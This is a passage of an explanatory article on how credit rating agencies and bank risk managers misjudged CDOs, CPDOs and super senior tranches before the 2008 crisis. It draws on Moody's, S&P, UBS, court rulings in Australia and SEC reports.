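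| Diversity score | Defaults that reach the senior tranche | Chance that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 or more | 0.003% |
| 14 | 5 or more | 0.04% |
| 10 | 4 or more | 0.1% |
| 7 | 3 or more | 0.4% |

According to Witt, a score of 20 clearly earned the senior tranche a AAA, while a score of 10 put its rating about two notches lower. The score depended on assumed correlations between defaults. For a large pool of similar bonds, it could not exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so the 14 percent correlation that Moody's assumed between two subprime bonds implied a score of at most 7.

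Few securitized bonds had ever defaulted when Moody's analysts set these correlations in 2000. In their published paper, they acknowledged that the figures rested on "a priori views" about how different types of asset were related. Witt understood the figures to be educated guesses from conversations with analysts who covered each type. Moody's kept the correlations with only slight changes for nearly five years.

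A typical CDO of 1999 to 2002 was about one-third RMBS, and the rest ranged from commercial mortgages to credit cards and aircraft leases. After heavy losses on some of these other assets, buyers moved toward CDOs made almost entirely of mortgages. The average Moody's diversity score of CDOs built from lower-rated tranches fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

Witt thought a method that assumed independent defaults no longer suited such pools. Working nights and weekends, he designed a replacement that included correlation explicitly, and Moody's published it in August 2004. By his calculations, it would have required more protection below AAA tranches than the old method did. In June 2005, his superiors chose the copula instead. Witt accepted the decision as reasonable and believed the new correlations came from a more systematic study of data.

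The new figures were 27 percent for two subprime bonds issued a year apart and 4 percent for a subprime bond and a "midprime" one, whose borrowers had somewhat better credit. These are copula correlations, the *ρ* in the formula above, and Witt warned against comparing them directly with the older default correlations. With *p* at 5 percent and *M* at −2, a correlation of 27 percent gives a default rate of about 24 percent, and a correlation of 4 percent gives about 10 percent. A CDO that mixed the two kinds of bond therefore looked well diversified, although both depended on house prices.

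Witt wrote that, with hindsight, both the old and the new correlations should have been higher, but that the historical data would have made a large increase hard to justify at the time. Moody's models drew on fairly recent history, in which house prices had never fallen sharply across the whole country. Any committee that accepted the correlations also accepted the models' implicit assumption that such a fall would not happen.

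### What the committees had in front of them

The committee had the analysts' case, the model's results and whatever its members already knew. According to Witt, a month or two passed between the bank's first call and the sale, and the analysts worked on other deals in that time.

The directors who chaired the committees had little time to question the models. In Witt's time the American derivatives team had about 80 analysts, each managing director had 15 to 20 direct reports, and the number of deals was growing by 50 percent a year. The same directors were responsible for the rating methods and for monitoring old deals, with no independent research staff. Investment banks hired away the best quantitative analysts, and Witt once lost a strong candidate because his superior refused to pay another $20,000. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "in a reactive mode almost all the time". At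 the time he thought Moody's was spending far too little on getting the ratings right, though he did not think they were wrong.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff found similar problems when they examined the rating agencies, according to the SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008). None of the agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs, and they did not always document significant parts of the process, according to The Global Treasurer's *SEC Finds Shortcomings in Credit Rating Agencies' Practices* (2008). At two agencies, CDO staff did not appear to grow in step with the number of deals. Internal documents also showed that two agencies had issued some ratings while questions from the analysis were still open, according to Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*.

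The examiners also collected e-mails. In one, quoted in *Rating agencies conflicts of interests revealed in SEC report*, an analyst who worked on RMBS wrote, "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now." Another analyst complained that her firm's model did not capture half of a deal's risk, and added that the firm would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. But Griffin and Tang point out that the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing messages among more than two million that the SEC examined, so the e-mails cannot show how common such doubts were.

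### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang, two finance professors, looked for stronger evidence in data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the information that one of the three major agencies had used to rate them. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's model would have allowed to be rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

To check that the agency's model was a normal one, the researchers built a simple copula simulation. Its results matched the model's closely, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual AAA share was only 0.49. The actual share was larger in 84 percent of deals, and the average difference was 12.1 percent of the CDO.

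The agency added the most to the AAA shares of the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest modeled AAA shares, the modeled share was 42.6 percent and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, for a total of 69.4 percent. In the fifth with the largest modeled shares, the agency added almost nothing and the total was 85.3 percent. As a result, CDOs with very different pools had AAA tranches of similar size.

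An agency could have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or a guarantee that covered some losses. Griffin and Tang tested these explanations and found that they did not account for the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades later, which would be surprising if the committees had known something favorable that the model left out.

The published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), also checked the default standard that the agency applied. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own AA standard. After accounting for both departures, the AAA tranches had on average only enough protection for a BBB rating. The 2009 version estimated the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

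The study covers one agency, which Griffin and Tang do not name, and it cannot show what any committee member was thinking. But it weakens the explanation that the committees simply trusted a bad model, because the agency's own data included the model's figure for the AAA tranche, and the actual tranche was larger.

Two studies suggest that financial incentives and competition influenced CDO ratings. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new deals used more favorable assumptions than the one that monitored old deals, and CDOs with more favorable initial assumptions were more likely to be downgraded. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* examined competition between Moody's and S&P. The two agencies disagreed considerably about correlations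 and even about the quality of the pools, yet their AAA tranches were typically the same size. Each agency tended to make the AAA tranche larger than its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

### Who paid for the ratings

Issuers paid for the ratings, and a few large arrangers brought most of the business. In the SEC's sample of 368 CDOs made from RMBS, 11 arrangers accounted for 92 percent of the deals, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. An agency that lost one of these arrangers as a customer could lose many deals.

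Witt gives an example of what such a customer could ask for. Rick Michalek, a Moody's lawyer, read deal documents so thoroughly that the banks' legal bills rose. In late 2003 he and Witt worked on two CDOs from Citigroup that would issue short-term debt to investors such as money market funds. Citigroup promised to buy it if nobody else would. Witt found the documents "impenetrable" and feared that they hid conditions under which Citigroup could refuse to buy the debt, but Michalek could review them effectively.

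Witt recalled that about a year later, a banker at Goldman Sachs asked him not to assign Michalek to the firm's CDOs for the next year and threatened to call Witt's superiors if he refused. Witt discussed it with Michalek and agreed, because he thought Michalek might lose his job over a complaint. He planned to consult Michalek informally on difficult sections. A formal record of later Goldman deals would show only that some lawyer had reviewed them, not that the customer had objected to the reviewer most capable of understanding the documents.

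Witt was told to get the ratings right first and maximize profits second, and he thought Moody's management sometimes acted on those priorities. He recalled that when its commercial mortgage group tightened its standards at the start of the crisis, the group's market share fell from about 75 percent to about 25 percent. Issuers took their deals to agencies that gave higher grades, so one agency's stricter standards did little to protect investors. Witt believed only regulation could solve this.

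### The agencies' defense

McDaniel and Yoshizawa argued that changing who paid would only move the conflict of interest, because investors also gain or lose from ratings, depending on what they own or want to buy, and many are issuers themselves. Because issuers paid, Moody's could publish its ratings free to everyone at the same time. Analysts could not discuss fees or own securities of the companies they rated, and a committee made each decision. These rules limited a fee's influence on an individual analyst but did not stop a bank from threatening to take its business elsewhere.

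The two executives also denied that Moody's ratings came straight out of a model, and said its results were "but one factor" for a committee to consider. Witt, who chaired such committees, recalled that they relied largely on the model when rating CDOs. Griffin and Tang's results suggest that judgment did play a large part at one agency and usually enlarged the AAA tranche.

McDaniel and Yoshizawa said that Moody's analysts had warned about weaker mortgage lending since 2003 and had steadily raised the protection they required. Before a AAA tranche of a 2006 subprime RMBS lost any money, more than half the loans would have had to default, with only half the homes' appraised value recovered, a loss of roughly a quarter of the pool. This is a fair defense of the ratings on the top RMBS tranches, but not of the AAA ratings on CDOs built from BBB tranches.

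McDaniel and Yoshizawa of Moody's mainly argued that "neither we – nor most other market participants" had fully foreseen how far and how fast the housing market would fall. Moody's downgraded some 2006 subprime securities in November and December 2006 and took broader action in April and July 2007. McDaniel and Yoshizawa said that earlier data had looked much like data from the recession of 2000 and 2001, and that they waited for actual performance instead of reacting to market sentiment. The Senate subcommittee recounted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that downgrades then came in the hundreds and later the thousands. It did not accept that the failure was only one of foresight, and also blamed the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and inadequate staffing.

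Froeba (2010) told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that most CLOs, which are CDOs made from corporate loans, had remained highly stable through the crisis. He had led Moody's CLO team and co-chaired most of its rating committees, so he was judging his own committees' work. If he was right, issuer payment and a committee vote did not always produce bad ratings, and much of the difference between good and bad ratings lay in what went into the pool and how well anyone could estimate its risk.

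## Two modelling errors behind the AAA ratings of CPDOs

In 2006 and early 2007, S&P and Moody's gave their highest rating to some constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which were leveraged credit bets. S&P's committee relied on a false statistic from the arranging bank, and Moody's used a model with a bug in its code. CPDOs contained no mortgages, and the market for them was small. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) cites estimates of sales by March 2007 ranging from under $2 billion to more than $5 billion. But an Australian court and the American markets regulator later examined these ratings with access to internal e-mails, so outsiders know far more about what each committee understood than they do for most mortgage CDOs.

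### How a CPDO made and lost money

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the CPDO in about April 2006. A company created for the deal sold notes to investors, kept their money in cash as collateral, and sold credit default swaps on two indices that together covered 250 North American and European companies. The yearly premium on such a swap, called the spread, is a percentage of the debt insured. In mid-2006 the average spread on the two indices was about 36 basis points (0.36%).

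The company could insure up to 15 times as much debt as it had raised, or $1,500 for every $100 from investors. At 36 basis points, that $1,500 brought in $5.40 a year on top of the interest on the cash. The notes could therefore pay up to two percentage points above LIBOR, at a time when AAA corporate bonds paid roughly LIBOR.

Every six months the company closed its swaps and sold new ones on the updated indices. If the spread had risen in the meantime, the company had to pay to close the old swaps, because they earned a lower premium than new ones. The seller of a five-year swap loses about 4.5 times the rise in the yearly premium, so a rise of 10 basis points cost the company $6.75 for every $100 invested. The new swaps paid $1.50 more each year, so the company needed four and a half years to earn back the loss unless the spread fell again. The strategy depended on mean reversion, the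 tendency of spreads to drift back toward their long-term average.

A formula set the size of the bet. Gordy and Willemann give a typical version:

leverage = multiplier × (value of all future payments − current value of the assets) / (spread × years remaining)

The difference in brackets is how far the company was short of what it needed to pay investors. When it lost money the shortfall grew, so the formula required it to insure more debt, up to the limit of 15 times. ABN Amro's own staff compared this to doubling the stake after each loss, which usually lets you "bet yourself out of the hole". The Australian notes started at the limit and stayed there for as long as they lasted.

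If a CPDO's assets grew enough to cover all future payments, it closed its swaps and held cash until the notes matured. If the assets fell to 10 percent of the original investment, it closed its swaps and returned whatever remained. Cont and Jessen (2012), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations (CPDOs)*, found that the worst case for investors was a lasting rise in spreads, even if no company in the indices defaulted. They also found that a designer could make default on the notes as unlikely as desired by accepting larger losses when it did happen. S&P's grades did not reflect those larger losses because they were based only on the probability of default.

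### The statistic that S&P did not check

Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought CPDO notes and sued after losing more than 90 percent of their money. Justice Jayne Jagot's 2012 Federal Court of Australia judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* describes how S&P came to rate the notes.

S&P simulated about 100,000 possible ten-year histories of the spread. For a AAA rating, the notes had to default in less than 0.728 percent of them, or fewer than 728 runs in 100,000. Gordy and Willemann give S&P's formula for the spread, *S*:

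d log *S* = κ(θ − log *S*) d*t* + σ d*W*

The left side is the change in the logarithm of the spread over a short time d*t*. The spread returns to its long-term average θ at speed κ. The random term d*W* is a draw from a bell curve with variance d*t*, and the volatility σ scales it. In the simulation, the notes were more likely to default when volatility was higher and less likely to default when the long-term average was higher. The second result was odd, because spreads rise when investors expect more companies to fail. Higher spreads brought in larger premiums, but the model did not add company defaults to match.

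ABN Amro knew about the 0.728 percent threshold and had a good idea of S&P's method. S&P had rated other products for the bank, and the two ABN Amro executives who mainly dealt with S&P over this rating were former S&P employees, according to Euromoney's *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry*. The bank ran the simulation itself and found inputs that passed. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had effectively "gamed" the model, intentionally or not.

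The table compares the bank's inputs with the evidence and with the figures S&P finally used.

| Input | ABN Amro's proposal | Evidence in 2006 | S&P's final figure | How the committee treated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average spread | 100 basis points | Little more than half that since the indices began | 40 for one year, then 80 for nine | Questioned and changed it |
| Volatility | 25% | About 28% | 15% | Trusted the bank's claim about past data |
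| Speed of return to average | 40% | Reasonable | 40% | Kept the proposed figure |
| Starting spread | 36 basis points | About 36 at first, then falling | 36 | The analysts' report did not mention it |
| Gain at each six-month renewal | 7% | Defensible, but not cautious | 7% | The analysts' report did not mention it |

S&P at first assumed a volatility of 35 percent, the figure it had used for another product on the same indices, and estimated the long-term average spread at 72 basis points. The notes failed the AAA test if either figure replaced ABN Amro's. The bank pressed S&P to adopt its inputs. In five written messages it asserted that the average volatility since the indices began had been 15 percent, and S&P believed it. Justice Jagot could not establish how the bank had arrived at that number.

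The volatility would have been easy to check. An analyst takes the daily changes in the logarithm of the spread, finds their standard deviation, and multiplies it by the square root of about 250, the number of trading days in a year. The indices had only about two years of history, so the data would fit in one column of a spreadsheet. When the spread is 36 basis points, a volatility of 15 percent implies a typical daily move of about a third of a basis point, and 28 percent implies nearly two thirds. Justice Jagot found that a reasonably competent agency would have made the calculation.

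The analysts' report to the rating committee recommended the bank's figures, including the 25 percent volatility, but added that the results for 15 percent were perhaps the most valid. The committee's members knew that spreads had been at or below about 40 basis points for some time, so they rejected a long-term average of 100 and decided that S&P must also consider lower spreads. But they wanted to combine those spreads with the volatility they believed the market really had, so S&P replaced the bank's 25 percent with 15 percent. The true volatility was 28 percent.

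Under the formula, with a long-term average of 80 basis points, the spread in the long run is above about 142 basis points 2 percent of the time if volatility is 28 percent, but above only about 110 if volatility is 15 percent. Justice Jagot concluded that S&P could not rationally have rated the notes AAA without the mistake about volatility.

S&P assumed a long-term average of 40 basis points for one year and 80 for the next nine, although it knew from its own modeling that the notes would miss the AAA threshold if the 40 lasted for two years. Justice Jagot found no rational basis for the choice except that the notes passed with one year and failed with two. This was a different kind of failure, and a better understanding of the model would not have prevented it, because S&P already knew the result of each assumption.

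The report did not discuss the assumed 7 percent gain, although removing it and changing nothing else lowered the modeled rating from AAA to below investment grade. Swaps with less time left usually cost less, so after six months the CPDO could expect to buy back protection for slightly less than it had sold it for. S&P also left out a cost that could offset this gain. When agencies downgraded companies in the indices, the CPDO had to close its swaps on them at a loss.

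After the launch, several potential investors asked whether S&P had allowed for this cost. ABN Amro decided not to ask S&P because it feared opening "a can of worms" and delaying its sales. Its staff believed that S&P's cautious assumption about defaults made up for the omission, but they had no evidence for this and chose not to check.

### Later notes rated as copies

In early August 2006 S&P ran the same model for an Australian dollar version called Rembrandt 2006-2, again with a starting spread of 36 basis points. By 5 September, when S&P issued the rating, the spread had fallen to 31.85. A lower starting spread meant less premium income, and ABN Amro knew that even 35 would make the rating "borderline", but the bank did not tell S&P about the fall. S&P's staff had not noticed how much the result depended on the starting spread, although the bank's early modeling had shown this. At 31.85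 the notes would have failed the AAA test, even with the false volatility.

By 10 October S&P had discovered the problem with the starting spread and decided that the volatility should be 25 percent. By 12 October ABN Amro had calculated the true volatility as 29 percent. Nevertheless, on 31 October S&P gave a AAA rating to a third set of notes, Rembrandt 2006-3, without running any model. ABN Amro had described these notes as a carbon copy of the previous ones, and S&P treated them as an existing deal to which its old assumptions still applied. The new notes would not have earned AAA at a volatility of 25 percent, or at the current starting spread even with the volatility left at 15 percent.

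Some of S&P's staff objected in e-mails around that time. One called the situation "a crisis in CPDO land", and another later suggested telling ABN Amro that S&P had "messed up". A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model!" Euromoney reported S&P's reply that these exchanges showed the opposite of a rubber stamp, since serious analysis produces conflicting views. The e-mails show real disagreement, but it did not stop the rating of 31 October. S&P's reason for approval had also changed, because its staff had believed the 15 percent figure in the summer but knew by October that it was wrong. Software reviewers take a similar shortcut when they pass a change because it looks like one they approved last month. This is safe only if the earlier approval was sound and nothing relevant has changed since.

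### The investors' losses and S&P's liability

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a company that managed and sold investments for councils, bought both sets of Rembrandt notes. The AAA rating was decisive for LGFS and for every council that bought from it. LGFS bought A$10 million of Rembrandt 2006-2 for an insurer whose investment policy prohibited derivatives. LGFS had written that policy but did not realize the notes were derivatives. It later bought A$45 million of Rembrandt 2006-3, sold about A$16 million of it to the 13 councils, and kept most of the rest.

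When the financial crisis began, spreads rose and stayed high. S&P cut the notes to BBB+ in February 2008, when their assets were already below 40 percent of the original investment. Under its own rules, LGFS could not hold notes rated that low, so it sold its remaining notes to its parent company and lost almost A$16 million. The councils' notes reached the 10 percent floor in October 2008.

Justice Jagot ruled on 5 November 2012 that S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS had misled investors and acted negligently. The experts agreed that a competent agency had to test a CPDO under both expected conditions and exceptional but plausible ones. S&P had not done this, and its two most important inputs were unreasonably optimistic. Greenacre and O'Connor, in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*, point out that S&P was liable because its process was unreasonable, not because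 the rating proved wrong. The judge also rejected arguments that the councils were partly to blame for their losses.

The Federal Court of Australia set the damages in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013). It awarded the councils about A$15.9 million in total, which the three firms had to share equally. ABN Amro and S&P also each owed LGFS A$7,985,092 for LGFS's own losses and A$1,058,333 toward a settlement LGFS had paid to the insurer. S&P's total came to about A$14.3 million before interest and costs.

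S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS appealed. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) reports that S&P by then accepted that the rating was flawed, and argued mainly that it owed the investors no duty of care, since it had no contract with them and did not know who they were. S&P said that holding it liable would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees". On 6 June 2014 the three appeal judges unanimously upheld the finding of liability, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). S&P had known that buyers of these notes would rely on its grade, and that there could be at most 80 of them. The judges dismissed all the appeals and accepted only a cross-appeal about how to divide the claims, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*.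 The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes the 2012 ruling as probably the first in which any court held a rating agency liable for negligence and misleading conduct.

The appeal judges also thought that the investors could not have checked the rating themselves. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes their ruling that council officers "could never have asked the right questions". Clarke and Edwards doubt that English courts would agree. They worry that the decision lets investors recover losses without having tried to assess the risk, and suggest that a buyer who cannot judge a product should hire an adviser or invest in something else. This advice is reasonable for a large bank but less helpful for the councils, because their trusted adviser was the firm selling them the notes.

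### The bug that Moody's concealed

Moody's had no existing model for CPDOs, so it wrote one in the summer of 2006. It gave its first CPDO rating in September, and by the end of the year it had rated the notes of 12 companies. The SEC (2010) later investigated those ratings.

In January 2007 a Moody's analyst in New York was working on a CPDO for an American investment bank and had to find out why the bank's own model gave a different result from Moody's. The cause was an error in Moody's code, which had raised the modeled ratings of 11 of the 12 companies by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, on notes worth just under $1 billion in total. The rating committees had approved all these notes without anyone noticing the error. It was found only because the bank had solved the same problem with separately written software.

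A committee in Europe, where the banks had sold the notes, had to decide what to do. On 24 January one member wrote to the committee's chair that Moody's faced a serious risk to its reputation. The member preferred more lenient assumptions that kept the rating changes small, and wanted to avoid even "a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but left the existing ratings unchanged.

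On 27 April, after more analysis, the committee voted against downgrading the notes. The notes were mostly performing well, so its members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. The SEC identified three improper considerations behind the vote. The committee feared for Moody's reputation while the European press was already criticizing another of the company's rating methods. It also worried about how a downgrade would affect investors who had relied on the original grades, and it did not want to confirm a competitor's published criticisms of Moody's CPDO ratings.

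Moody's rules required committees to consider only analytical factors and never to hold back a rating because of its effect on Moody's or on investors. The committee included two managing directors and three other senior staff. They understood the error, its size and the notes it affected, and they hid it, so more expertise on the committee would have made no difference. The secrecy also misled other people at Moody's, including an executive who certified the company's rating procedures to the SEC two months later without knowing about the vote.

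In January 2008 the committee began to downgrade the notes, citing rising and unstable spreads. The spreads were a real reason by then, but citing them also concealed the earlier decision. The Financial Times revealed the error on 20 May 2008, using internal Moody's documents. On 1 July Moody's admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it later dismissed three managing directors. The SEC concluded that members of the committee had believed they could break the rules without detection. It did not bring a fraud case because its jurisdiction was uncertain, as the committee had met in Europe and European banks had arranged and sold the notes there.

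Moody's then found a separate coding error in the model it had used since late June 2008 to monitor CPDOs. Risk.net reported in *CPDOs under review as Moody's announces further error* that the error affected €854 million of notes and would probably lower their ratings by another one or two notches. The original bug had also affected three of the deals.

### How much the errors mattered

Fixing the bug would not have produced sound ratings. Aa3, three notches below Aaa, is still a very safe grade, and the notes were nowhere near that safe. In March 2007, a month after Moody's corrected the code, it gave its top grade to a CPDO from UBS that insured only financial firms. That grade required a modeled chance of default within a year of less than 1 in 250,000, but the UBS notes defaulted that November.

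Gordy and Willemann investigated why the models gave such results. Moody's model set each company's spread according to its credit rating, so a company's spread could not rise much faster than the spreads of others with the same rating. Gordy and Willemann could identify four of the firms in the UBS deal, including bond and mortgage insurers. All four kept ratings of A or better until the deal failed, but by then the market had lost confidence in them and their spreads had risen several times over.

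S&P's model also underestimated how far the average spread on the indices could widen. Gordy and Willemann ran it from 20 March 2007, when the average spread was 31.6 basis points, using the higher volatility of 25 percent that S&P had adopted by then. In 10 million simulated years, the spread never passed 102 basis points. The actual spread reached 144.5 within 12 months and went far higher later in 2008.

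Corporate spreads in late 2007 were roughly comparable to those of 2002, so failing to anticipate them is harder to excuse than failing to foresee the worst of the crisis. In the journal version of *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, Gordy and Willemann also found that both agencies' models failed statistical tests on data from before the crisis, because large daily moves had been more common than a bell curve would predict. Raising S&P's volatility assumption back to its original 35 percent would have matched the average size of the moves in those years but not the frequency of very large ones.

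The Financial Times also reported, from leaked documents, that when Moody's corrected its bug it made two other changes to the model that pushed the ratings back up. Moody's rejected a third change because it "did not help the rating". Gordy and Willemann could not confirm what the changes were, but tried reversing the likely ones. In 20 million simulated paths, the spreads of the three rating grades they studied still never all reached their actual levels at the same time. They concluded that neither the bug nor the later changes were fundamental to the failure of the CPDO ratings.

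S&P's false statistic had a more direct effect, since the court found that the correct figure would have ruled out an AAA rating for those notes. The model behind the rating was also poor, but checking that one number would have been enough to stop the approval. ABN Amro or another bank could still have designed a safer-looking CPDO that passed. Later issuers roughly halved the interest and fees on their notes, which reduced the leverage they needed, and the agencies rated those CPDOs AAA too.

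Other agencies had already reached harsher conclusions with the data available before the crisis. Gordy and Willemann describe two reports from April 2007, the month Moody's committee voted to leave its ratings unchanged. Fitch tested the early CPDOs against extreme events and said they did not deserve even a AA rating. DBRS, a smaller agency, found that reasonable models could support BBB as easily as AAA.

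## What bank executives and supervisors saw when they approved the risk

Executives at a large bank set limits on how much risk each business could take and read reports that compared the bank's positions with those limits. They did not vote on individual CDO tranches. Supervisors relied largely on figures from the same systems. A position that added nothing to the reported risk could therefore grow very large before anyone at the top had to make a decision about it. The Swiss bank UBS accumulated about $50 billion of super senior CDO tranches in this way.

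### How a position can disappear from value at risk

To calculate value at risk, or VaR, a bank chooses a period, such as one day, and a confidence level *c*, such as 99 percent. VaR is then the loss for which

P(loss > VaR) = 1 − *c*

If daily price changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, the calculation is short:

VaR = *z* × *σ* × *V*

*V* is the value of the position, and *σ* is the standard deviation of its daily percentage changes, which analysts usually estimate from past prices. At 99 percent confidence, *z* is 2.33. A bank that holds $100 million of bonds with a *σ* of 0.5 percent has a VaR of 2.33 × 0.005 × $100 million, or about $1.2 million. It should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year, but VaR does not measure how much more.

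Now suppose the bank holds a $1 billion super senior tranche rated AAA. AAA prices have barely moved in the past, so the bank's analysts set *σ* at 0.01 percent, and VaR is only $233,000. Next the bank hedges this risk by buying a credit default swap on the tranche. If the analysts assume that the hedge gains exactly what the tranche loses, the combined position never changes in value, so its *σ* and VaR are both zero, as they would be for a $50 billion tranche.

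But the hedge in this example covers only the first 3 percent of losses.

| Loss on the $1 billion tranche | Payment from the hedge | Loss to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (0.1%) | $1 million | 0 |
| $30 million (3%) | $30 million | 0 |
| $100 million (10%) | $30 million | $70 million |
| $400 million (40%) | $30 million | $370 million |

Past price changes were all far smaller than 3 percent, so the hedge looks complete in the bank's data. The losses that could hurt the bank are in the last two rows, and nothing like them has happened yet.

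### What UBS's senior managers did not see

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), attributes $21.7 billion of this to super senior CDO tranches, the bank's largest source of loss.

UBS's CDO desk kept many of the top tranches of the CDOs it arranged, because those tranches paid too little interest to attract other buyers. The desk could still profit from them because UBS charged all its businesses the same low internal rate for money, based on the whole bank's AA+ credit rating, and even a very low yield exceeded that rate. The profit on each dollar was small, so the desk needed very large holdings to earn much. At an illustrative margin of 0.1 percent, $50 billion of tranches would earn $50 million a year. The eventual write-downs on the tranches equaled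 more than 400 years of that income.

The desk hedged many of the tranches in one of two ways. In some trades it bought protection on a single tranche, often from monoline insurers, companies that specialize in guaranteeing bonds. UBS did not account for such an insurer becoming more likely to fail as the CDOs it insured lost value. In other trades, which UBS called AMPS, the desk hedged whole portfolios, but only against losses on the first 2 to 4 percent of their value. If UBS had hedged the entire $50 billion this way, the protection would have covered $1 billion to $2 billion.

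UBS's risk staff relied heavily on the tranches' AAA rating and considered them "VaR neutral", meaning that holding more of them would not raise the bank's measured risk. The tranches therefore did not appear in key internal risk reports. Senior managers saw figures for mortgage positions that excluded hedged positions, and UBS's systems counted a tranche with 2 to 4 percent protection as hedged. Nobody gave these managers a concise total of the bank's subprime positions. By August 2007, UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs in positions that would lose money if the American mortgage market fell and 66.1 billion in positions that would gain.

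Other safeguards relied on the same optimistic assumptions. The executive board's main tool was stress testing, in which analysts estimate the bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis. UBS's scenarios drew on historical statistics, and its staff had rejected harsher ones as unrealistic. Bank capital rules required little capital against the tranches because of their rating. Most businesses had no limit on the face value of their holdings. Senior managers had discussed limiting the size of the balance sheet since 2005, but a risk subcommittee decided against hard limits as late as March 2007.

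A list of the bank's holdings by face value would have shown the $50 billion without any model, but it might not have changed the decision. UBS's managers believed that the tranches were nearly free of risk and that the desk could sell them quickly if necessary. By the end of the boom, the CDO business could continue only as long as UBS and its competitors kept these tranches, and UBS's fixed income managers saw their ability to keep them as one of the bank's strengths.

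### Approval after the purchase

UBS required approval for these transactions, but its staff approved them one at a time and fairly late in the process. For the AMPS hedges, staff started the approval procedure only after UBS had bought or kept the tranches. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission suggested that approval of the tranches themselves may by then have been a "fait accompli".

UBS had another review procedure for new lines of business, and the investigators thought the hedging trades were numerous enough to need it. That review could have led to a cap on their total. UBS was preparing such a cap in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed. Software teams run a similar risk when they review many small changes separately, because reviewers can reasonably approve each change without anyone judging the resulting system.

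UBS's internal auditors repeatedly criticized approval procedures and the investment bank's computer systems, but in their many reviews of the investment bank they never warned about subprime securities. They came closest after Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment unit UBS had set up, lost money on similar assets. The auditors told the risk subcommittee how quickly losses could reach a CDO's AAA tranches. The subcommittee ordered a study, called a "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank faced similar risks, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun.

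### Whether anyone at UBS knew

The Swiss investigators found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had recognized the danger and deliberately ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn bigger bonuses. In the second quarter of 2007 the bank was still adding super senior tranches, and its fixed income managers were considering a request for higher limits to hold more. This suggests that they believed their own optimistic reports, though the evidence is weaker for anyone whose bonus depended on current profits.

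The investigation built on UBS's own inquiry, and the detailed report is confidential. The supervisor also had an interest in concluding that the danger was hard to see, since it admitted that supervisors had missed it too. But its explanation fits how the reports worked. Managers read accurate summaries of a measurement that left out most of the risk, and they did not question the measurement.

A research group at UBS published analyses of the subprime market and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From early 2007, a key question for the group was whether to value subprime securities with models or with the prices of the ABX, a set of indices of such securities. Anyone at UBS who had read this work could have concluded that the market was getting worse. But the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them.

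Traders also pressed risk controllers every day for quick, favorable decisions. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought this encouraged the controllers to check as quickly and as little as possible. It concluded that UBS had violated its legal duty of proper business conduct by failing to assess or limit the risk, but it took no action against individual leaders of the bank.

### How the SEC admitted five investment banks

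In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary program to supervise investment banks, called the Consolidated Supervised Entity program. A bank's brokerage business could apply to calculate its required capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard rule. In return, the parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. The banks wanted the more favorable capital treatment, and without a supervisor for the whole group they risked restrictions on their business in Europe. The SEC directly supervised five banks under the program: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

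After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Senator Charles Grassley asked the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, to audit the program. Kotz hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, as an expert adviser. Their findings appear in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008).

SEC inspectors were supposed to examine each bank before it joined, to verify the information in its application and check that it followed its own risk policies. The SEC approved four of the five banks before the inspection process was complete. It approved Bear Stearns in November 2005, before the inspectors issued their report in December and the firm replied in January 2006. It approved two other banks after the inspectors had sent them lists of deficiencies but before the banks had answered.

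The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets recommended the approvals. The inspectors worked in a different SEC office, which said that it had taken no part in the decision. The division told the auditors that it had discussed the problems with the banks and was comfortable with their answers. In its written response, it added that the commissioners had known about the inspectors' findings when they voted. If so, the commissioners approved the banks knowing that problems remained, relying on the division's view that the problems were not serious enough to justify waiting.

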